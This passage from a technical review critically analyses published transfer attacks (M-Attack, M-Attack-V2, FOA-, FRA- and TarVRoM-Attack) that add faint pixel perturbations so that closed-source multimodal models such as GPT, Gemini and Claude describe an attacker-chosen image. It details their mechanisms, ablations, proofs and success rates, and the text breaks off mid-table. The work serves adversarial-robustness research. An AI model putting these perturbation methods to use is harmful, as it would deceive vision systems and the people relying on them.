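Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, object to the use of cluster centres. A centre is an average of similar tokens, and averaging removes the differences that distinguish one object from another. They argue that the centres largely repeat what the global feature already contains. K-means also depends on its starting point, so the centres may drift between steps.

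Their attack, FRA-Attack, uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT) in place of K-means. The DCT rewrites a series of values as a sum of waves, from slow to fast. Applied to the $P$ patch tokens $e_0,\dots,e_{P-1}$ of a picture, it gives the components

$$F_k=\sum_{m=0}^{P-1}e_m\cos\!\Big[\frac{\pi}{P}\Big(m+\tfrac12\Big)k\Big].$$

The $k=0$ component is the sum of all tokens, which contains no information about differences between patches. Content that is identical in every patch cancels out of the other components. FRA-Attack discards the components below $k=10$, keeps the ten largest of the rest, and pairs them with those of the target by Sinkhorn transport. It again uses a regularisation of 0.1 and a weight of 0.2 alongside the global loss.

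Yuan and colleagues describe the remaining components as carriers of fine detail such as textures and edges. This is an overstatement for ViT-B/16, whose tokens run row by row through a 14 by 14 grid of patches, so the component at $k=10$ repeats about every three rows and describes broad horizontal bands. The cutoff removes only 10 of 196 components, and moving it to 5, 15 or 20 changed the average ASR by less than a point. Yuan and colleagues take this as a sign that low and high frequencies are well separated. It could also mean that the choice of frequencies hardly matters, and the sweep includes no run on the low frequencies alone.

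They also argue informally that the DCT components carry more information than the same number of cluster centres because the components are orthogonal. This does not follow, because the waves are orthogonal but the vectors $F_k$ need not be. For example, if every patch token were a multiple of one vector, all the $F_k$ would lie along that vector.

Before each step, FRA-Attack also applies a DCT to the pixel gradient and multiplies each frequency by $(1-d)^{1.5}$, where $d$ runs from 0 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. At $d = 0.5$, about 35% remains. The idea is that rapid pixel-to-pixel changes mostly reflect the individual surrogate encoder. This is compatible with the preference for high frequencies among the patch tokens, because even the fastest variation between 16-pixel patches is slow when measured in pixels.

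On 100 pairs and six victim models, this filter raised the average ASR from 62.8% to 69.0%, but the gain depended on the exponent. An exponent of 0.5 gave 60.5%, 1.0 gave 65.0% and 2.0 gave 63.0%, so a weak filter did worse than none and only a narrow range clearly helped. On 1,000 pairs, removing the filter from the full attack lowered ASR by 5.5 points on GPT-5.4 and 4.1 on Claude-Opus-4.6, but raised it by 2.3 on Gemini-3-flash. Smoother gradients seem to help on some models, though the best setting may partly reflect the sample Yuan and colleagues used to choose it.

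### What the patch loss adds to crop matching

Each of the three papers includes a run without its patch loss, which leaves the global comparison and the paper's other components in place. All three count an attack as successful at a similarity of about 0.5. The figures are ASR in per cent:

| Attack and form of patch loss | Victim models | Pairs per model | Without patch loss | With patch loss |
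|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack, 3 centres | GPT-4o; Claude-3.5 | 100 | 76; 12 | 76; 12 |
| FOA-Attack, 3 centres, then 5 after failure | GPT-4o; Claude-3.5 | 100 | 76; 12 | 81; 16 |
| FRA-Attack, DCT components | GPT-5.4; Claude-Opus-4.6; Gemini-3-flash | 1,000 | 38.7; 74.0; 48.1 | 44.5; 76.8; 50.8 |
| IAU-FOA, balanced transport | average of six commercial models | 100 | 69.2 | 81.2 |
| IAU-FOA, confidence rule | average of six commercial models | 100 | 69.2 | 85.5 |

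The result for FOA-Attack is weaker than Jia and colleagues suggest. They credit local alignment with the rise from 76% to 81% on GPT-4o. But in their separate test of cluster numbers, one pass with three centres also reaches 76%, the same rate as without any patch loss. On Claude-3.5, both rates are 12%. The gain appears only with the second attempt, which uses five centres.

A second attempt can succeed for reasons unrelated to the number of centres. The crops are random, so rerunning M-Attack on its failures would probably succeed on some of them too. Jia and colleagues report no such rerun. They report that further attempts with eight and then ten centres raised the success rate on GPT-4o to 84%, but either the added centres or the extra attempts could explain the increase.

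It is also unclear who decides that an attack has failed. The first pass over 100 images took 113 minutes and the second took another 104, so the second must have covered nearly all the images. That would fit the 88 failures on Claude-3.5, but not the 24 on GPT-4o. If the attack used the victim model's replies to choose which images to repeat, it was no longer a pure transfer attack, and the success rate after the second pass is a best-of-two result.

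FRA-Attack provides a cleaner comparison because it used 1,000 pairs per model. Its patch loss added 5.8 points on GPT-5.4, 2.8 on Claude-Opus-4.6 and 2.7 on Gemini-3-flash. Yuan and colleagues report that repeated runs differ by two to three points, so only the gain on GPT-5.4 clearly exceeds that variation, although the score rose on all three models.

The comparison does not show that DCT components are better than cluster centres. As evidence that they are, Yuan and colleagues report that average ASR rises from 36.5% for FOA-Attack to 54.9% for their own attack without the gradient filter. But their attack reaches 53.6% with the filter and no patch loss, so most of the difference must come from something else. One candidate is momentum, which combines each gradient with those of earlier steps. Removing it from FRA-Attack cut average ASR from 60.0% to 38.0% on 100 pairs. FOA-Attack's published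 algorithm has no momentum, but Yuan and colleagues say in general terms that all the attacks they compared used it, so the cause remains unclear.

IAU-FOA has by far the largest gain. Even with balanced transport, the patch loss raised successes from 415 to 487 in 600 attempts, and the success rate rose on all six models, by 7 to 20 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 100 pairs are easier than average, since the full attack reaches only 75.0% on 1,000 pairs. But M-Attack-V2's success rate drops by about as much on the larger set, so the advantage over other attacks does not depend on the easy sample.

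It is hard to say why the patch loss helps so much more in IAU-FOA. Jia and colleagues give it ten times the weight it had in FOA-Attack, use ten clusters from the start, and add two surrogate encoders to the three CLIP models. The weight alone is not a convincing explanation, because raising it to the same value in FRA-Attack slightly lowered the average ASR. Jia and colleagues also tuned the weight and the number of clusters for the full attack on the same commercial models, but did no such tuning for the version without a patch loss, which may exaggerate the gap between the two versions.

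FOA-Attack's ablation also includes a run with the patch loss but no global loss. It reached 78% on GPT-4o and 14% on Claude-3.5, slightly more than the run with only the global loss. M-Attack reached 73% and 10% on the same images. The attack can evidently work with patch tokens and no global feature. If the patch loss used uncropped images, as in the pseudo-code, this run would also show that an attack can match M-Attack without crops. More likely, both losses used crops, in which case the run doesn't test this. A run with the patch loss on whole images would distinguish the two cases, but none of the three ablations includes one.

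## What gradient and similarity measurements show

Because the surrogate encoders are open, researchers can follow an attack on them step by step and test the explanations for why it works.

### Similarity to the target

Li and colleagues compared whole-image, local-global and local-local matching. They measured the cosine similarity between the whole altered image and the whole target image, and the attack success rate (ASR) on victim models. Whole-image matching had the highest similarity but the lowest ASR.

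The high similarity is unsurprising because whole-image matching maximises it directly, while the crop methods raise it only indirectly. The low ASR is more informative. Whole-image matching evidently overfits to the surrogates, finding changes that bring their embeddings closer together but have little effect on a victim model. Li and colleagues interpret the result the same way. It also fits the older AttackVLM experiments, where matching to text did better than matching to a picture on the surrogate but worse on the victims.

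The comparison does not show why cropping reduces overfitting. Neither surrogate similarity nor ASR measures the "semantic details" that Li and colleagues credit. Any restriction that kept an attack from exploiting quirks of the surrogates should lower the surrogate similarity and raise the ASR, whether or not it added such details.

### The distribution of pixel changes

The other evidence for missing detail comes from failed attacks by older methods. Li and colleagues plotted the cumulative distribution of the alterations from these attacks and found it close to that of a uniform distribution. Their heat maps also show that the crop methods build up changes near the centre, while whole-image matching spreads them evenly.

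The cumulative curve is weak evidence. If it plots the values of the pixel changes, as such curves normally do, it doesn't show their positions. Shuffling all the pixels of a clearly fruit-shaped alteration would leave the curve unchanged.

M-Attack's own alterations also look uniform by this standard. If every value between -16 and 16 were equally likely, the average change would be 3.1% of the pixel range and the root-mean-square change 3.6%. The measured figures in the same paper are:

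| Attack | Average change | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform values (calculated) | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| M-Attack | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| AttackVLM | 3.4–3.6% | 4.0–4.1% |
| AnyAttack | 4.8% | 5.2% |
| SSA-CWA | 5.9% | 6.0% |

The most successful attack has pixel changes closest to a uniform distribution. SSA-CWA's are the furthest from uniform because it pushes almost every pixel to the limit of 6.3%. Two averages don't determine a distribution, but these don't suggest that uniform values make an attack fail.

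The heat maps are more relevant because they show positions, though the geometry of cropping accounts for part of the central build-up. Li and colleagues measured an ASR of 95% on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude-3.5 with the same M-Attack images. The difference must therefore come from how each model processes the images, which no map of the alteration can show.

The M-Attack-V2 paper bears more directly on the detail explanation, because it compares successes and failures of a single method. Zhao and colleagues found clearer target-like shapes in the successful alterations, and the successful attacks tended to have neat, centred target images. This gives some support to the view that recognisable content matters, but the evidence comes from looking at examples. A neat target with one central subject may also be easier to match because there is less to describe.

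### Gradients from overlapping crops

Zhao and colleagues tested whether two crops that share most of their area lead to similar pixel changes in the shared area. They computed the cosine similarity between the two crops' gradients, which is near 0 when the changes are unrelated.

One test compared the gradients of pairs of crops of various sizes, with the attack stopped at a fixed step. Overlap was measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two crops share divided by the area they cover together. Over 200 runs, the gradient similarity fell steeply as the overlap shrank, and it was below 0.1 once the IoU dropped under 0.8. The other test compared the source gradients of successive steps of M-Attack, and their similarity was almost zero.

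An IoU of 0.8 is a large overlap. Two square crops that each cover half of a 224-pixel picture are 158 pixels wide, and moving one sideways from the other by only 18 pixels lowers their IoU to 0.8. If M-Attack's crops are square and all areas between 50% and 100% are equally likely, only about a third of pairs overlap that much. Most pairs therefore lead to largely unrelated changes, even though the two crops show much of the same picture.

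Zhao and colleagues regard the low similarity between the crops' gradients as noise that destabilises the attack. I think the measurement alone doesn't settle that, because similarity would also be low if the crops added useful variety. Li and colleagues want each crop to contribute something new, which two crops with identical gradients wouldn't do.

A similarity slightly below 0.1 is also well above chance. Two random directions in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, one for each colour value in the shared area, typically have a cosine within about 0.01 of zero. A small common component can add up over 300 steps, which would help explain why M-Attack succeeds so often despite its erratic gradients.

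M-Attack uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, but cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest values. If a few pixels have very large gradients, two crops' gradients could have the same sign at many of the other pixels and still have a cosine near zero. The share of pixels with the same sign would be a more direct measure of whether two steps change the image in similar ways.

### The patch grid

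Zhao and colleagues trace the problem to the vision transformer's fixed patch grid. When a square crop covering 60% of the castle picture is enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, each 16 by 16 patch covers about 12 by 12 pixels of the original. If the next crop is the same size but lies 6 pixels further right and 6 further down, every patch border moves by half a patch. Each patch then mixes pixels from four of the old ones, although the IoU of the two crops is still about 0.87.

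The change then spreads through self-attention, where each patch token takes in information from the others. The new tokens change the attention weights, which alters the gradient for the whole crop. The gradients also have their large values concentrated in a few places, so a shift of a few pixels can stop the large values in one gradient from overlapping with those in the next.

For comparison, the paper shows gradient maps for ResNet-50, a convolutional network that slides the same small filters across the picture and has no patch grid. Its gradient pattern stays much the same when two crops overlap heavily, whereas in the transformer the strongest area jumps from the centre right of the picture to the lower left.

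The explanation is plausible, but its only support is example maps, and the two networks differ in more than the grid. Random crops also vary in magnification, which would change the gradients even without a shift. Shifting a crop by exactly one patch width would test the explanation, because the grid lines up again. If the explanation is right, the gradients should agree better than after a half-patch shift, even though the crops overlap less.

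### The moving target

The target crop causes a different kind of disagreement because it changes the embedding being matched, not the view of the source image. Two steps with the same source crop can therefore pull it in different directions. Zhao and colleagues object that M-Attack switches between severe target crops, which may lose the subject, and nearly complete ones, which hardly move the embedding and so add little information.

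Cropping the target image is probably the smaller problem, because the results hardly changed when Li and colleagues left it uncropped.

### How M-Attack-V2 steadies the updates

M-Attack-V2 keeps the random source crops but takes ten of them at every step and averages their gradients. It also compares each crop with several pictures. Slightly simplified, and with $\mathcal{L}(x,y)$ as a loss that falls when the embedding of crop $x$ approaches the embedding $y$, the gradient is

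$$g=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_{\delta}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(T_k(X_s+\delta),y_0\big)+\frac{\lambda}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\mathcal{L}\big(T_k(X_s+\delta),y_p\big)\Big].$$

Here $K=10$ is the number of source crops, $y_0$ is the embedding of the target image, and $y_1,\dots,y_P$ are embeddings of auxiliary images that resemble the target. In the main setting, $P=2$ and $\lambda=0.3$, so each auxiliary image has weight 0.15 and the target has weight 1.

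The attack takes its auxiliary images from the MSCOCO training set, choosing those whose CLIP embeddings are closest to the target's. For the fruit bowl, these would probably be two other photographs of fruit. The attack changes the target and auxiliary images only mildly from step to step, using crops that keep at least 90% of the area, random mirroring and rotations of up to 15 degrees. The paper also gives theorems about these changes, covering variance and drift of the target embedding.

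With these changes, the similarity between successive gradients rose from almost zero to about 0.2. Averaging alone could produce this increase. If the gradients of single crops have a cosine of 0.025 with each other, then two averages of ten of them have a cosine of about 0.20, because the common part survives the averaging and much of the rest cancels out. The gradients thus share a weak common direction that is mostly obscured in the gradient of a single crop. The encoder remains as sensitive to shifts as before.

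The attack's loss also fell faster with ten crops than with one, but going from ten to a hundred added little. In M-Attack-V2, faster progress on the surrogates goes with better transfer, whereas the earlier finding for whole-image matching was that a better surrogate score went with worse transfer. The two results are compatible if transfer depends on the surrogate score averaged over many random views, because an alteration that suits only one fixed view can't score well on that average.

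The effect of the auxiliary images is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues present them as a way to steady the goal, but two more photographs of fruit also contain information about fruit that the target image lacks. The additional examples might improve an attack even if its gradients were no steadier. A fair comparison would use the same number of slightly altered copies of the target image in their place.

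### Momentum

M-Attack-V2 also uses momentum. A gradient's weight falls by 10% per step, so it has about half its original weight after seven steps. Zhao and colleagues point out that in a crop attack, momentum reuses gradients from earlier crops. This matters most for corner pixels, which few crops include, because momentum can keep changing them between those crops. M-Attack-V2 also borrows a scaling from the Adam optimiser, which divides each pixel's update by the typical size of its recent gradients so that a few unusually large ones do not dominate.

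They note that momentum does not directly make the gradients more similar. When Li and colleagues added it to the original M-Attack, the ASR rose from 78% to 91% on Gemini-2.0 but fell from 95% to 93% on GPT-4o and from 29% to 20% on Claude-3.5. In M-Attack-V2, replacing the Adam version of momentum with plain sign steps changed the ASR very little on GPT-4o (99% against 98%) but a lot on Claude 3.7 (67% against 46%). The value of momentum seems to depend on the victim model.

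### Fewer steps and smaller steps

If the updates are more consistent, the attack should need fewer of them. Zhao and colleagues report that M-Attack-V2 has a higher ASR after 100 steps than M-Attack has after 500 on all six commercial models they tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

A hundred steps of M-Attack-V2 take more computation than 500 steps of M-Attack. By the paper's count, a step of M-Attack takes 3 units of work per encoder of the same size, and a step of M-Attack-V2 takes $K(3+P)$, which is 50 in the main setting. The totals are therefore 5,000 units for M-Attack-V2 and 1,500 for M-Attack. M-Attack-V2 also uses a different surrogate ensemble, so the gap in results can't be credited purely to steadier gradients.

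A smaller version with two crops per step is a better test of efficiency. It took only 2.1 seconds longer per image than M-Attack (24.1 versus 22.0) because a graphics card processes the crops in parallel. Its ASR was 13 points higher than M-Attack's on Claude 3.7 and 6 points higher on GPT-4o.

The most convincing sign of consistency comes, I think, from varying the size of the steps:

| Victim model | Step size | M-Attack ASR | M-Attack-V2 ASR |
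|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.25 | 46% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 87% | 95% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.25 | 67% | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1 | 96% | 98% |

A pixel that moves up or down by 0.25 at random typically ends up about 4 units from its starting value after 300 steps, while one that always moves in the same direction reaches the limit of 16 after 64 steps. Small steps should therefore hurt an attack with erratic directions much more than one with steady directions, and they did on both models. M-Attack-V2 also changes pixels more on average, by 3.8% of the pixel range compared with 3.0%, as expected if fewer of the updates cancel out.

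### One alteration for many pictures

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar diagnosis in a different way in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*. Their attack, TarVRoM-Attack, computes a single alteration per target image that should work on any source image, including ones the attacker has never seen. If the target image shows fruit, adding the same faint pattern to an image of a castle, a street or a dog should make the victim model describe fruit.

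For each target, the attack optimises the alteration on 20 source images. A simple extension of M-Attack would then randomly choose three things at each step: the source image, the crop of that image and the crop of the target. Lu and colleagues call this triple randomisation and argue that it turns the optimisation into something close to a random walk. In their plots over 300 passes, the loss falls slowly and the gradients vary strongly. Both improve when the attack uses several views of the target.

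The main setting uses four views. Three are random crops, and the fourth is a square around the point where the surrogate encoder's attention is highest, so it is likely to contain the main subject. M-Attack-V2 and TarVRoM-Attack both make the goal steadier. M-Attack-V2 avoids severe target crops, while TarVRoM-Attack keeps the random crops and relies on having several to even out their differences.

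TarVRoM-Attack also compares patch features by optimal transport. It gives more weight to clusters in the source image that resemble some part of the target, because one alteration for many pictures cannot depend on cues that occur in only one of them. This weighting is similar to the confidence rule that Jia and colleagues used to relax balanced transport. The optimisation starts from an alteration that has already been useful for many targets. To find it, the attack repeatedly adapts a common starting point to several targets and moves it towards the average of the results.

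Lu and colleagues tested each alteration on 30 unseen source images. At a threshold of 0.3, the attack success rate was 61.7% on GPT-4o and 56.7% on Gemini-2.0, compared with 38.0% and 36.8% for the best earlier universal method. On Claude it was only 15.9%, compared with 10.9% for the best alternative.

Steadier supervision accounts for about half of the gain. The ASR on unseen images developed as follows:

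| Version | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal baseline | 38.0% | 36.8% |
| With several target views | 46.7% | 44.7% |
| With the attention-based view as well | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| With weighted patch matching as well | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| With the learned starting point as well | 61.7% | 56.7% |

Even that half may come partly from extra optimization steps. The published algorithm takes a separate step for every combination of source image and target view instead of averaging the gradients of the four views, so each pass has 80 steps. If the baseline used one view, it took 20 steps per pass and 6,000 in 300 passes. The four-view attack without the learned starting point takes 8,000 steps in 100 passes, where its ASR was 42.3% on GPT-4o and 39.0% on Gemini-2.0. With roughly equal numbers of steps, its advantage over the baseline shrinks to between two and four points.

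The learned starting point has a similar complication, because the algorithm learns it from the same pool of targets it is then tested on. Lu and colleagues report that the method also works for targets outside that pool.

In their comparison, M-Attack's alterations had an ASR of 91.2% on GPT-4o when left on the source images they were computed for, but only 3.4% when added to other pictures. The alteration seems to work together with the picture underneath, perhaps by turning existing edges and surfaces into something that encoders represent as fruit. If M-Attack painted faint but recognisable fruit over the castle, that fruit should often remain visible to the model over a street or a dog. The alteration on its own therefore mostly lacks recognisable details of the target, though the altered picture may still contain some.

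## What the formal arguments prove

Li et al. and Zhao et al. also give mathematical reasons why matching crops should work. One result compares the loss from matching parts of two images with the loss from matching the whole images. Another bounds the noise in an average of several crop gradients, and a third bounds how far the embedding to be matched drifts from the target's. All three results concern the surrogate encoders and not the victim model, so they can't show that an attack on an unseen model will succeed.

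### Matching parts and matching wholes

The appendix to the M-Attack paper describes each image in two ways, by a single feature vector and by the vectors of its parts. With one vector per image, the transport cost is simply the distance between the two vectors. With parts, it is the cost of the cheapest plan that pairs them. Li and colleagues state that, "under mild conditions",

$$W_{\text{parts}}\le W_{\text{whole}},$$

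and they take this to explain why local matching produces stronger attacks. The only condition they name is that the two images partly overlap in content.

The argument is a sketch. It assumes that the source parts lie close to corresponding target parts, so that the best plan can pair nearby parts. But the inequality holds only if the pairs are closer together on average than the two whole-image vectors, which is what the sketch was supposed to prove.

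Matching whole-image features does not guarantee that the patch features match. Suppose each patch feature is a single number, the whole-image feature is the average of the patch features, and the cost is the squared distance. If the source patches are at 0 and 2 and both target patches are at 1, then both averages are 1, and the cost of matching the whole images is 0. But every source patch is 1 away from every target patch, so the cost of matching the patches is 1 under any plan.

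Li and colleagues require a cost that satisfies the triangle inequality. Squared distance doesn't satisfy it, but plain distance does, and it gives the same costs of 0 and 1. The claim also fails when the source and target share some content. With source patches at 0, 1 and 2 and three target patches at 1, the cost is still 2/3 for the parts and 0 for the wholes. The same happens with directions. If two source vectors of equal length point 60 degrees to either side of the target's direction, their average points straight at the target, although each has a cosine of only 0.5 with it.

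When the whole-image feature is the average of the local features, the inequality is reversed. The average distance between paired local features is at least as large as the distance between the two whole-image features.

With a real encoder, either cost may be lower, because a CLS token is not a plain average. Suppose two images contain the same patches in different places, and the encoder gives each patch the same vector wherever it appears. The patches then match perfectly, but a whole-image feature that depends on layout will differ. The proposition therefore holds for only some image pairs, and the condition about shared content does not identify which ones.

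M-Attack doesn't compute the optimal transport plan, because local-local matching pairs crops at random. If both images have parts at 0 and 2, the optimal plan has a transport cost of 0, but random pairs are 1 apart on average. In local-global matching there is only one target vector, so every plan sends every source crop to it. M-Attack does reduce the transport cost in this case, but without the choice of partners that Li and colleagues claim as the advantage of local matching. FOA-Attack fits the proposition more closely because it computes a plan with the Sinkhorn algorithm.

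Even a correct version of the inequality would prove little about transfer. It compares two ways of measuring the same pair of images, so it could hold for the clean castle picture and the fruit picture before any attack. It does not show that optimising one measure produces a better alteration than optimising the other. The inference from a lower cost to a stronger attack also conflicts with the experiment in which whole-image matching had the highest surrogate similarity and the lowest success rate. However, that experiment measured similarity between whole images, so it didn't directly test the cost between parts.

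### The noise in an average of crops

The variance theorem concerns M-Attack-V2's average of several crop gradients. Let $g_1,\dots,g_K$ be the gradients of $K$ crops, $\mu$ the mean gradient over all possible crops, and $\sigma^2$ the average squared distance of a single gradient from $\mu$. Let $\bar\rho$ be the average correlation between the deviations of two crops from $\mu$, meaning the cosine of the angle between them. Zhao and colleagues state that

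$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}g_k-\mu\Big\|^2\;\le\;\sigma^2\left(\frac1K+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\right).$$

The bracket is the share of a single crop's variance that may remain after averaging:

| Number of crops $K$ | Remaining share if $\bar\rho=0$ | Remaining share if $\bar\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.109 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.10 |

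The value 0.1 is only an illustration. The real value can't be calculated from the measured similarities between crop gradients, because they compare whole gradients, while $\bar\rho$ compares what remains after subtracting the mean. With a value of 0.1, ten crops remove 81% of the variance and another ninety remove only 8% more. This agrees with the small benefit Zhao and colleagues saw on the surrogates when they went from ten crops to a hundred.

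The proof has a gap. Expanding the squared average gives one term for each crop and one for each pair of crops. The term for a pair is the average of $\rho\,a\,b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the lengths of the two deviations and $\rho$ is their correlation. Zhao and colleagues replace it with $\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$ and cite the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. That inequality limits the average of $a\,b$ to $\sigma^2$, but it does not justify averaging $\rho$ separately from the lengths.

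Suppose half the time both deviations have length 3 and point the same way, and the other half both have length 1 and point in opposite ways. The average correlation is 0 and $\sigma^2=(9+1)/2=5$, so the formula for two crops gives an upper bound of 2.5. But the average of the two deviations has a squared length of 9 in the first case and 0 in the second, or 4.5 on average. The step would be valid if the correlation were not negative on average and were unrelated to the lengths, as it would be if all deviations had the same length. The theorem does not state such an assumption, and it is not obviously true of crops in general, since a crop that contains a sensitive part of the picture may have a much larger gradient than others.

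Another way to repair the theorem for M-Attack-V2 is to use the fact that the attack draws its crops independently. For a given altered image, the crops' deviations are then independent, so the terms for pairs average to exactly zero and the variance is $\sigma^2/K$. In this case $\bar\rho$ cannot be negative, so the stated bound holds, but it is higher than necessary when $\bar\rho$ is positive.

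The formula subtracts $\mu$, which already includes whatever the gradients share because all crops come from the same image. Zhao and colleagues are therefore mistaken in arguing that the shared image rules out zero correlation. The middle column of the table gives the actual values for independent crops, and the variance does not level off at 10%. Returns still diminish, since the first ten crops remove 90% of the variance and the next ninety only 9%.

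Less variance means each step more closely follows $\mu$, the gradient of the average score on the surrogates. If some quirk of those encoders has the same effect in every crop, it is part of $\mu$ and remains after averaging over more crops. The theorem also doesn't cover the momentum and gradient rescaling that M-Attack-V2 applies later in each update. It therefore doesn't determine how many crops are worth computing for a particular victim. On two commercial models, the success rate was still higher with 40 crops than with fewer.

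### How far the target drifts

The drift theorem is about the other side of the comparison, the embedding that the source crops have to match. Zhao and colleagues define drift as the average distance between the embedding used at a step and the embedding of the unaltered target image. They make three assumptions:

- If a picture changes by a distance $d$ in pixel values, its embedding moves by at most $L\,d$.
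- M-Attack's target crops change the pixel values by at most $\alpha$ on average, and the milder changes in M-Attack-V2 by at most a much smaller $\tilde\alpha$.
- The embeddings of the auxiliary images lie on average within $\delta_{\text{aux}}$ of the target's.

It follows that

$$\text{drift of a target crop}\le L\alpha,\qquad \text{drift of an auxiliary image}\le L\tilde\alpha+\delta_{\text{aux}}.$$

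The derivation is sound, but it doesn't show that auxiliary images drift less than target crops, because a quantity's true value may be far below its upper bound. Suppose $L\alpha=1.5$, $L\tilde\alpha=0.3$ and $\delta_{\text{aux}}=0.6$. The bounds are then 1.5 for target crops and 0.9 for auxiliary images. The true drifts could still be 0.3 for the crops and 0.6 for the auxiliary images, which is the opposite order.

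With real encoders, the bounds may be too loose to be informative. Two embeddings of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so a bound above 2 excludes nothing. $L$ must also cover the worst case, and adversarial alterations are close to it because they move the embedding a long way with small pixel changes. M-Attack's alterations have a root-mean-square size of 3.6% of the pixel range. If one of them moves an embedding by 0.5, the bound for a crop that changes pixels by 20% must be at least $0.5\times20/3.6\approx2.8$.

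The assumption that $\tilde\alpha$ is much smaller than $\alpha$ is doubtful too. Mirroring, one of M-Attack-V2's mild changes, replaces nearly every pixel with one from the other side of the picture. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the largest permitted rotation moves content near a corner by about 41 pixels, while enlarging a central crop of half the area to full size moves content near the crop's corners by about 46. The theorem measures how much the pixels change, and by that measure these changes aren't clearly milder than M-Attack's crops, even though mirroring may hardly change an encoder's output.

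The estimate of $\delta_{\text{aux}}$ also needs a correction. Zhao and colleagues suggest $2(1-\cos)$, where $\cos$ is the cosine between the embeddings of the target and an auxiliary image. For unit vectors this is the squared distance rather than the distance, so it is too low whenever the cosine is above 0.5. At a cosine of 0.8, for example, it gives 0.4, but the distance is about 0.63.

The theorem makes M-Attack-V2 look worse than it is in one respect, because the auxiliary images have only 0.3 of the total weight of 1.3 in the loss. The remaining weight of 1 is on the mildly altered target image, whose drift is at most $L\tilde\alpha$. With these weights, the combined bound is $L\tilde\alpha+0.23\,\delta_{\text{aux}}$.

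It is also unclear whether less drift is better. Local-global matching has none, but Zhao and colleagues want some drift because they believe nearby embeddings help describe the target's content. Whether these embeddings help depends on the direction of the drift, and the theorem covers only its size.

### What a proof of transfer would need

A proof that an attack transfers needs an assumption that connects the surrogates to the victim. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) analyze a case with a very strong assumption, that two networks give the same output for every input but the internal vectors of one are a transformed version of the other's. Any change to the input then has the same effect on both networks' outputs. A change added directly to the internal vectors usually does not. If the transformation is a random rotation in 512 dimensions,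 the effect on the second network averages zero, and its typical size is about 4% of the effect on the first.

Crop matching changes the input image, using a surrogate's embeddings to measure progress. If the victim's encoder produced the same embeddings as the surrogate, only rotated, the altered castle picture would be exactly as similar to the fruit picture in the victim as in the surrogate, because rotation preserves angles. The attacker wouldn't need to know the rotation, because the target is also a picture and the victim's encoder would apply the same rotation to both.

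Assuming that the victim's encoder is close to a rotated copy of the surrogate would prove transfer, but it would make cropping pointless. Whole-image matching reaches the highest similarity on the surrogate, so it would also do so on the victim and should be the most successful attack. In the experiments it was the least successful. The commercial models' encoders are therefore probably not close to rotated copies of the surrogates, and a theory of crop matching has to explain how an attack can exploit what two different encoders have in common.

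Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, make a weaker assumption for image classifiers, that the surrogates are a sample from a population of models. They measure transfer by the average loss an altered image causes across that population. The transferability error is the gap between this average and the highest average any permitted alteration could reach. Their bound on this error is lower when there are more surrogates, and when the surrogates are less complex and less dependent on one another.

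That bound is far too loose to be useful for the few surrogates in crop attacks. At 95% confidence, it is about $\sqrt{91/N}$ times the largest possible loss, where $N$ is the number of surrogates, even with fully independent surrogates, the most favourable constants and no penalty for complexity. For the four encoders of M-Attack-V2, this is 4.8 times the largest possible loss, which the error can never exceed. The bound rules out nothing with fewer than 92 surrogates. Yao and colleagues also survey earlier theory on transfer, including data, surrogates, optimisation and victim models, and none of the results they describe is about cropping.

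Their approach suggests a possible argument for crops. If a victim model responds to a whole image roughly as a surrogate responds to a random crop of it, the average score over many crops would estimate the victim's response. Neither M-Attack paper proves or tests this assumption, but researchers could test it on open encoders left out of the surrogate ensemble. If it holds, the crop-averaged score should be a better predictor than the whole-image score of which altered images succeed against the left-out encoder.

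## Success rates on commercial models, 2025 to 2026

No proof covers the commercial models, so only trials can show whether an attack works on them. Unless stated otherwise, the perturbation budget is 16, the attack takes 300 steps and the attack success rate (ASR) threshold is 0.3.

### GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0 and Claude-3.5

Li and colleagues tested M-Attack on 100 image pairs, with GPT-4o matching the keywords. The figures are percentages:

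| Victim model | ASR | At least a quarter of the keywords | At least half | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 82 | 54 | 13 |
| GPT-4.5 | 95 | 82 | 53 | 15 |
| Gemini-2.0 | 78 | 75 | 53 | 11 |
| Claude-3.5 | 29 | 31 | 18 | 3 |
| Claude-3.7 | 37 | 30 | 16 | 3 |

On GPT-4o, the judge counted 95 successes, but at least 13 of those descriptions contained no target keywords, so the judge must have found only a general likeness. Only 13 descriptions contained all the keywords. Matching every keyword is a hard test, though, because a model may omit one even when it describes the real target image. The rate at which the model mentions all the keywords for the real image would be a fairer ceiling than 100%.

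Li and colleagues got the 29% for Claude-3.5 with a step size chosen for that model. Moving each pixel by 0.75 per step instead of 1 raised the ASR from 26% to 29%, and the share of descriptions with at least one keyword from 24% to 31%. On GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0, scores fell by only a point with the smaller step. An attacker who didn't know which model they were attacking would therefore lose little, but the Claude-3.5 figure is slightly inflated because the step size was chosen on the same images used for the test.

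### A thousand images and stricter thresholds

Both Li and colleagues and the FOA-Attack group also ran tests on 1,000 pairs. Jia and colleagues reran M-Attack for comparison with FOA-Attack, which gives two measurements of M-Attack by different groups. The table shows the ASR in per cent as the similarity threshold rises:

| Victim model | Threshold | M-Attack, original | M-Attack, rerun | FOA-Attack |
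|---|---|---|---|---|
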